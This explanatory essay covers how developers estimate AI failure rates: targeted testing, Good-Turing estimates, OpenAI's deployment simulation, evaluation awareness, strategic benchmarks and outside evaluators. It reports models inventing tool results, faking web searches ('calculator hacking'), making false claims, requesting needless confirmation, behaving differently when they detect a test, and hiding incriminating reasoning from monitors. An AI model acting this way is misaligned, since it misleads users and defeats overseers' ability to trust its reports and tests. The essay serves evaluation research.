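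A targeted search makes failures look much more common than they are, but developers can correct for this if they know how they chose the tests. Suppose 1% of tracks are difficult, and the agent crashes on 4% of those and never on the rest. Its true crash rate is 0.04%. If the developers take half of 1,000 tests from the difficult tracks, they will see about 20 crashes. They have tested difficult tracks 50 times as often as the agent would meet them, so they count each crash as 1/50 of a crash. That gives 0.4 crashes in 1,000 tests, which matches the true rate of 0.04%. With 1,000 random tracks, they would probably have seen no crashes.

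Uesato and colleagues did the same with a continuous estimate of difficulty. If p(x) is how common the starting conditions are in normal use, they drew test conditions in proportion to

p(x) × √f(x)

and gave each failure a weight proportional to 1/√f(x). If f is accurate, this choice gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of tests. If f is inaccurate but never zero where failures are possible, the estimate is still right on average, though a few heavily weighted failures can make it unstable. To get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000.

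The method depends on earlier versions failing in ways related to the final version's failures. If training has removed every old failure and created a new kind, testers who follow the predictor will look in the wrong places. Developers can reduce this problem by using half their tests on random cases. Uesato and colleagues suggest using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures and the targeted estimate otherwise, so that the procedure needs at most about twice as many tests as random testing alone.

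Developers can use one language model to search for failures in another. Anthropic released a tool for this, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company using it. An auditor model then plays the people and software in that situation during a conversation of many turns with the model being tested. A third model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery, so researchers can concentrate on the worst ones.

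In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, which used 111 descriptions to test 14 models, some models reported an invented company to outsiders even when its supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water in the sea. A researcher who wrote only tests about serious crimes would not have discovered this. But the scores depend on the scoring model's judgement, and the model under test may detect that the situation is artificial. Petri's situations also don't come from a known distribution of real use, so researchers can't reweight the failures to estimate a failure rate the way Uesato and colleagues did.

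### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a company has been recording failures from real use and has 200 of them. It sorts them into kinds and finds that 30 kinds have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about

30 / 200 = 15%

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. To see why it works, suppose that a record picked at random from the 200 had arrived last. It would have been a new kind at that point only if no other record was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 200.

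In symbols, let pₖ be the chance that a failure is of kind k. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once among n failures is

E[N₁] = Σ n pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by n gives Σ pₖ (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that a failure is of a kind not seen in the n − 1 failures before it. The company doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is for this estimate. With 200 records, the estimate is rough. If another 20 kinds have appeared twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 23%.

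The 15% is also the share of failures that would remain if the company repaired everything on its list. If the system fails once in 1,000 uses, it would still fail about once in 6,700 uses after repairs that removed every known kind of failure and created no new ones.

However, 15% is a share of failures, so the company can't tell from it how many kinds remain unseen. There could be 50 or 50,000, and a single one could do more harm than everything on the list. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its records. If it files every misread negation under one heading, it will have fewer kinds that appear only once, and so a lower estimate, than if it gives each sentence pattern its own heading.

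The most important assumption is that the company records failures as they occur in use, each an independent draw from the same distribution. Results from a deliberate search violate this assumption. If testers find one successful trick and produce 200 variations, no kind of failure will appear only once, and the estimate will be zero however much they have missed. If the company pays testers only for new discoveries, every kind will appear once, and the estimate will be 100% even if they have found nearly everything. Records from real use can also mislead, because they omit failures that nobody notices or reports.

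### What a list can't tell developers

A list of failure modes doesn't include how often each one happens. Microsoft's service failed every test sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", but that matters little if customers rarely write such sentences. Developers who know about this failure can count such sentences in real messages and weight the failure by their frequency, as with the pedestrian detector's errors at night.

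Passing every test on a list is also weak evidence that the system is safe. The three commercial services passed simple fairness tests, always labeling sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the services may still be unfair, just not enough to fail such easy tests.

The problem gets worse when developers use the list to improve the model. They can generate thousands of training examples from a template, and the model may learn the template without learning how negation works. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar when they restarted their final agents from conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found a remaining failure quickly, but one humanoid got through all the old cases and still fell in others. The driving agents had fewer than 20 old cases that could occur in the test. They passed all of them, but the typical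 agent still crashed on about one random track in 1,000.

Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests of each kind out of training, and by having someone who hasn't seen the templates write new ones after each repair. The number of reported failure modes can also mislead when used to compare products. A company that reports 40 may have a worse model than one that reports five, or it may have searched harder. A buyer would have to run the same search on both models to find out.

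## Forecasting failure rates from real traffic

Developers with a list of failure modes still need to estimate how often each one will occur in use. For a chatbot, they can do this before release by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In its trials, the method usually predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, but some of the estimated rates were badly wrong.

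### Why language models strain the held-out test

Developers of a program that reads digits can at least describe the distribution they want to sample, because the program has one task. A general-purpose language model has no fixed task, since people bring it homework, code and personal troubles, in a mix that depends on who signs up and what the model can do.

Developers write test prompts by hand, generate them with another model or pick real prompts that caused trouble before. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests use the last method. These tests help developers find failures and compare models, but models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use, and the size of the gap differs between behaviours. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) gives both rates for several OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden harassment in 21%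 of its answers to the challenging prompts but in only 0.063% of its replies in real use, a ratio of about 330 to 1. For sexual content the ratio was about 60 to 1. GPT-5.4 and the three earlier models tested had no failures on the extremism prompts, although all four produced extremist content in real use.

A further difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently when they do.

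### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Call the model now in use Y and the unreleased model X. Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Pick recent conversations with Y at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have X write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the automated graders and record how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
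5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results.

Let r_c(X → Y) be the rate at which model X shows misbehaviour c when replying to model Y's old conversations, and let r_c(X) be the rate in X's own real use. The forecast is that these two rates will be equal. This assumes that people will bring X the same kinds of conversation they brought Y, and that the simulation reproduces the conditions in which X will answer.

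Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded each reply.

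The forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They also exclude OpenAI's coding product and the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts for nine of the harmful-content categories. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

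| Release | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (retrospective) | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (blinded) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The methods differed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. If neither method were better, a split that one-sided would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the challenging prompts, so those prompts predicted no direction. Without those three, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven.

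The retrospective results are weaker evidence than the blinded ones, because researchers who already have the real rates may settle on a procedure that happens to fit them. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. These final forecasts were therefore blinded, but OpenAI did not have them when it released the model.

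### Comparing the forecast with "nothing will change"

The team had also registered two comparisons of the simulation's estimated rates with other estimates. The first set of estimates assumed that each of the 20 rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The second came from Challenging Prompts, whose rates the team converted into estimates of real rates by fitting a line for each category to the three earlier models. Each p-value in the table is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the simulation's if neither method were better.

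| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, with errors in the comparison data corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

In every version, the simulation did no better than the assumption of no change. In the last two versions it did better than the challenging prompts, but Williams and colleagues don't regard the final figure as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Both corrections made the simulation look worse. A line through three points is also a weak baseline for comparison.

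How the team scored the forecasts helps explain the first result. For each category, the loss per reply was

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and q the real one. If both are small and the forecast is k times the real rate, the loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about

q(k − 1 − ln k)

An error by a given factor therefore counts for more when the behaviour is common. Here are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

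| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in misstated tool results almost exactly. But it underestimated false claims by a factor of 2.5, and lost slightly more there than it had gained on tool results. Without the false-claims category, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that the grader for false claims is known to be less precise, so the overall result depends heavily on one of the less reliable measurements.

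The simulation came closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues emphasize the first group because large changes matter most to release decisions. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected for large changes.

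### The error in forecasting calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found it by auditing a simulation of that release, so the method could have alerted OpenAI beforehand. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear. Instead, it became three times as common, and its actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

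To find where such errors came from, the team also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own release. The total error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations. The second measures how far the simulated conditions differed from ChatGPT's, and it accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of this mismatch was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since corrected.

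OpenAI now tries to cancel such errors by comparing two simulations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its next flagship, it had both Sol and GPT-5.5 reply to the same GPT-5.5 conversations. If the simulation halves the rate for both models, the ratio between the two rates is still right. OpenAI predicted, for example, that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the procedure. Developers who keep improving a simulation need to rerun the old version occasionally to complete the fifth step.

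The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour also has a detection limit, which the team calculated in advance. The team assumed that an audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind with a true rate of 0.003% should appear about 20 times and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten such kinds, the chance of missing any is at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds. The assumption that it catches everything that appears ten times rests mainly on its having caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

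### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

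A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

To see how this can mislead developers, suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it thinks it is being tested and at rate b when it doesn't. Let t be the share of test items that it recognizes as tests, and u the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests. Then

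rate in use − rate in test = (t − u)(b − a)

Suppose the model recognizes every test and behaves perfectly in it, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. With u = 5%, the test shows no misbehaviour, while the rate in use is 0.95%. A larger test of the same kind would not help, because it would contain no information about b. In a simulation where t equals u, the test rate matches the rate in use whatever a and b are. The figures for GPT-5.2 suggest that t was close to u in its simulated chats.

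Santos-Grueiro (2026) generalises the argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If models can respond to signs of a test, two models may behave identically on any finite set of tests but differently elsewhere, so the test results cannot distinguish them. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply with its instructions when a prompt openly signalled a test. The model complied perfectly on those prompts, but its behaviour changed when the signal was only implicit.

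That experiment shows that awareness can change behaviour, but the model had been trained to react that way. The evidence from commercial models is less direct. Williams and colleagues used automated monitors to flag cases where awareness appeared to have affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The monitors flagged such cases more often in alignment tests than in simulated chats, but they relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused a decision.

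OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes findings from two outside groups. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in a simulated security exercise, but often considered that the setting might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the exercise overstates the danger.

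Replaying real conversations removes the obvious clues that a model is being tested, but it may not fool a model that is careful enough. *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that such a model could assume it is being tested until it sees something its testers could not have produced, such as the factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. The post concludes that developers can trust tests of what a model tends to do only if they have independent reason to believe the model isn't gaming those tests.

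### New uses, outside tools and graders

Replayed conversations contain only what people asked of the old model, so they may include no requests that depend on a new ability, such as managing someone's email. Failure rates also drift while a single model is in use, often by more than they change between releases, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available. Their simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how a person and a model influence each other over a long exchange. Early trials with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

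A coding assistant uses tools to read files, run programs and contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model use them on live systems could cause the harm that the developers want to predict. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. The simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some online services. A judge then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all.

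Later models did slightly worse on this measure, with 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra had 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions and Sol had 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from a mix of models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. Unvoiced awareness could still have influenced the result.

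The forecasts also depend on the graders. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies and a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the measured rate will be about 20 per 100,000, twice the true rate. The forecast may still match the rate measured after release, because the same grader makes the same mistakes both times. A match therefore shows that developers can predict the grader's output, but they have to check its accuracy separately. Some graders look for dishonesty in the model's written reasoning, and they will work less well if models reveal less there. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

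### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside auditors can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They had three GPT-5 models write new replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

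Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat was weakest in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to be working in the background. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled contained at most two messages from the user. The good results for ordinary chat may also not extend to other companies' models, because WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI models.

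Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but both judges could share the same bias. Better evidence comes from comparing the ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. The two rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

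OpenAI could check WildChat's accuracy only because it had the private data. The company also chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions and decided which conversations to leave out. The team registered its forecasts publicly and reported a correction that weakened its result, which makes selective reporting less likely. But nobody outside the company can recompute the real failure rates.

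### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can avoid relying on old conversations by releasing a model to a few users first and measuring what happens. These users make new kinds of requests, react to the model's answers and connect it to real tools, but they also receive its bad replies. Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, the same number as for car crashes. Users receive all 96 of those bad replies in a staged release, but none in a simulation.

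The first users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI first released Astra only to its own staff, monitored every use of tools, and sent alerts to people who could stop the work. It warns that such internal results don't directly measure safety outside the company, but they can help check a simulation's forecast. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in internal coding, and monitoring of real internal work found an increase of similar size. The forecast had an advantage, though, because some of the replayed sessions came from a nearly finished version of Sol.

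Testing with real users doesn't reveal a problem if developers measure the wrong thing. OpenAI first released the sycophantic GPT-4o update to a small group of users, but it recorded whether they liked the answers. A simulation would also have missed the problem unless it included a grader for sycophancy or an audit noticed it.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes finding failures that nobody has thought of by having a reasoning model study how users respond. A complaint or correction may reveal a mistake that no grader was looking for. A simulation that stops after one reply leaves out these reactions. However, users can react only to what they notice, and someone who gets the right sum may never learn that the model only pretended to search.

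Developers still need tests with difficult prompts. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's shift towards real traffic, because for most forbidden content, typical performance matters more than what a determined user can extract. For rare and severe failures, what a determined user can extract matters more. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

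A simulation can spare users some of the harm from more common failures, but only if it is accurate. OpenAI learned the real rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 from conversations that had already taken place. At 35 cases per 100,000 replies, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 250 cases.

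## Changing what developers are rewarded for

OpenAI chose to check its forecasts against real traffic, and it could stop at any time. Companies win customers with high scores and early releases, so reformers have looked for ways to reward developers for finding failures, or to have someone else look for them. How well each idea works depends on who does the testing, what the testers can see and what the developer stands to lose.

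Even a government-run test can fail if the company knows what the test looks like. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Oxford computer scientist Gal (2024) recalls that US regulators caught Volkswagen in 2015 selling cars that switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted about 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. Gal concludes that evaluators should always assume someone wants to break their test.

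### Keeping the tasks secret

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, treat a benchmark as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything people use it for, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know about others, but wants only a high published score. Write F for the set of all tasks, f(θ) for the score of model θ on task f, and µ(f) for the task's share of real use. The evaluator wants to maximize

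u(θ) = the sum of µ(f) × f(θ) over all tasks in F

The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then picks a model, and the evaluator runs the test and publishes the result.

Suppose people use a model equally often for coding, medical questions in English and medical questions in Hindi, but the evaluator has no Hindi tasks. The developer can build one of two models.

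| Model | Coding | English medicine | Hindi medicine | Average in use | Average on the evaluator's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Broad | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the evaluator publishes its list of tasks, the developer will build the specialized model, and users will be ten points worse off on average.

Truong and colleagues prove that any fixed, published set of tasks can cause this problem if it leaves something out. For any model that doesn't get the top published score, there could be a missing task that the model does so well, and that matters so much, that the model would be the best one for society, yet the developer would have no reason to build it. The theorem establishes only that such cases exist. If skill at medical tasks in English carried over fully to Hindi, for example, leaving out the Hindi tasks would do no harm.

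Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret, draws one task at random and publishes the model's score on it. If the developer thinks the task will be in Hindi with probability p, it expects the specialized model to score 90 − 60p and the broad one to score 80. It will build the broad model if p is above 1/6. The evaluator still has no Hindi tasks, so the method works only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. If the developer has never thought of Hindi either, it will still build the specialized model.

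Let π be the developer's belief about how likely the evaluator is to draw each task, and let B be the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. Truong and colleagues show that

u(best model) − u(chosen model) ≤ 4B × TV(µ, π)

Here TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between µ and π. It is 0 if the developer's beliefs match real use and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The chosen model does at least as well as any other on average under π, and replacing π with µ can change the average difference between two models by at most 2B × TV. This argument gives a limit half as large as the published one.

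Even the smaller limit is loose. In the example, B is 50 points. If the developer gives Hindi a probability of 20% and each of the other subjects 40%, TV is about 0.13 and the limit is about 13 points, but the actual loss is zero because the developer builds the broad model.

### What each published score gives away

A score from one task is too noisy to rank models. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3 points. But each task the evaluator reveals also helps the developer work out what the test covers. After the evaluator has revealed m tasks, Truong and colleagues' limit on the loss is

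4B × m / (m + |F|)

where |F| is the number of possible tasks. The formula suits a developer who starts with correct beliefs about real use and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen |F| tasks. (The assumption printed in the paper gives those beliefs the weight of only one task, which would make the protection fade much sooner.) With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed each round, the limit exceeds B by the 14th round. It then guarantees nothing, since no choice of model can cost more than B.

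The evaluator can slow this down by finding out what its tests miss and adding new tasks. It might learn about gaps from users' reports of failures or from a review of which languages and skills it covers. Let ρ be the share of the test's sampling that the evaluator shifts towards newly found gaps in each round, and σ the standard deviation of a model's scores between tasks. Truong and colleagues recommend using this many tasks per round:

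k = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

For scores between 0 and 1 with σ = 0.3, 400 possible tasks and ρ = 10%, the formula gives two as the best number of tasks. Their average would have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, which is too large to reliably compare models a few points apart. The formula adds the score's variance to a limit on the loss, with equal weight on each. An evaluator who wanted a reliable ranking would have to give the variance much more weight.

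The researchers also simulated the game with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. The tasks drew on eight underlying skills, but the evaluator knew only 90 tasks, which involved four of those skills. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds when the evaluator never corrected its test, but rose and then fell when it did. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating the test slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default.

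No real company took part, so the simulation can't show whether developers would respond this way. Adding tasks is also slow. HELM, a well-known public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, although researchers published hundreds every year.

### Who holds the private test

Developers' own private benchmarks give them no reason to broaden a model, because they already know what the tests contain. Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Outsiders can't verify the score, and OpenAI did not give results for other companies' models or describe how it had built or checked the tasks.

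Ganhotra wants every leaderboard and internal benchmark to come with an audit trail. The trail would include the results of manual checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaks, and a separate score for any part of the benchmark with fewer faults. OpenAI's audits of its two recommended coding benchmarks did not meet this standard because the company did not publish its verdict on each task.

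Buyers who can't inspect a test have to trust whoever runs it, but publishing the tasks lets developers train for them. An outside body could ease this conflict by publishing its checking procedure immediately and the tasks after it stops using them.

Gal also recommends separating the people who design a safety test from those who try to make the model fail it. The attackers should push the measured risk as high as they can, while the designers should close loopholes that make the measurement meaningless. Someone who does both jobs may not try hard enough to make the model fail, or may try so hard that they tune their prompts on the test questions.

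### Model validation in US banks

In 2011, the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked for a similar separation at banks. Banks use models to approve loans, value investments and estimate losses, and the staff who build or profit from a model have little reason to look for its faults. The agencies' *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who could get the models changed.

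Under the guidance, people who built a model, used it or had a stake in whether it passed were generally not supposed to validate it. Validators needed enough skill to understand the model and enough authority to take problems to senior managers. Banks could support this by basing validators' pay on the quality of their reviews. If validators found significant faults, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the faults were fixed. Banks also had to review each model at least once a year.

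The supervisors considered held-out tests an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period its developers had not used to build it. They also warned that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, since users who enjoyed the model's flattery had little reason to complain.

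Under the guidance, banks have a selfish reason to comply because the bank as a whole bears the risk of a bad model. AI developers have less of this incentive when other people bear most of the losses. Internal validators still work for the company they check. To judge whether validators had real influence, the supervisors suggested looking for cases in which their work led to changes. Such changes are harder to fake than complete documentation, though validators could pad their record with trivial corrections.

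On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, but gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers' place in the organization. It drops the annual review and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the new guidance. They can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

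The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly changing. The agencies planned to ask banks and others for information about AI before deciding what more to do. Anyone who cites the 2011 text as a model for regulating chatbots is therefore citing rules that US bank supervisors have withdrawn and replaced with guidance that does not cover chatbots.

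Evidence that the 2011 guidance reduced model failures is hard to find. Both versions of the guidance rest on supervisors' experience and comments from the industry. A bank that stops a bad model before use also has little reason to publicize it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a third supervisor, did not adopt the guidance until June 2017, so researchers might be able to compare its banks with the others before and after that date, if they could get records of model failures.

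### Flaw reports from outsiders

People outside a company often find failures that its own testers missed, but they may not know whom to tell, and the company's terms of use may forbid the tests that revealed them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing from software security, where companies commonly invite outsiders to report weaknesses. Outside researchers would file standard reports and follow agreed rules. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would pass reports to other companies whose systems might have the same flaw.

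Offering rewards for reports of model failures lets a developer add searchers without adding staff, but someone still has to read the reports. A large reward might attract thousands of variations on one known trick, while a small one might not pay enough for weeks of careful work. As with any deliberate search, the number of reports is a poor guide to how often the model fails in use.

The paper is a proposal, so it can't show how many more failures developers would fix. A company could also accept reports and ignore them. Researchers can discourage this by setting a date after which they will publish the reports, but publication may help people exploit a flaw the company can't quickly repair.

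### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An outside researcher usually sees only a finished model. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement a month later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic plans three levels of access.

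| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Findings without approval, after any redactions | None named |
| 3 | About as much as an employee | Similar to level 2 | METR |

At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

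Confidentiality was difficult to negotiate. Details of how a company trains a model may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

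Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic itself chose METR, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften a criticism even if nobody can veto it.

The company compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Regulators choose those examiners and can act on what they find. None of the reported terms allows METR to stop a release.

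In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His company sells security services, but he is right about the arithmetic. Six people can still affect work they never read if they choose what to inspect without warning, because a developer who can't predict the choice has a reason to keep everything in order, as with Truong and colleagues' secret tasks. This only works if the evaluators have access to much more than they have time to check.

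### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI announced its first arrangements, which involve four organizations, on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the organizations' tasks.

| Organization | Subject of its work |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
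| Goodfire | How models change during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss |

Transluce's assignment addresses the problem of weak tests most directly. Its staff will examine whether OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and attempts to earn a reward without doing the task properly. The pilot lasts six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

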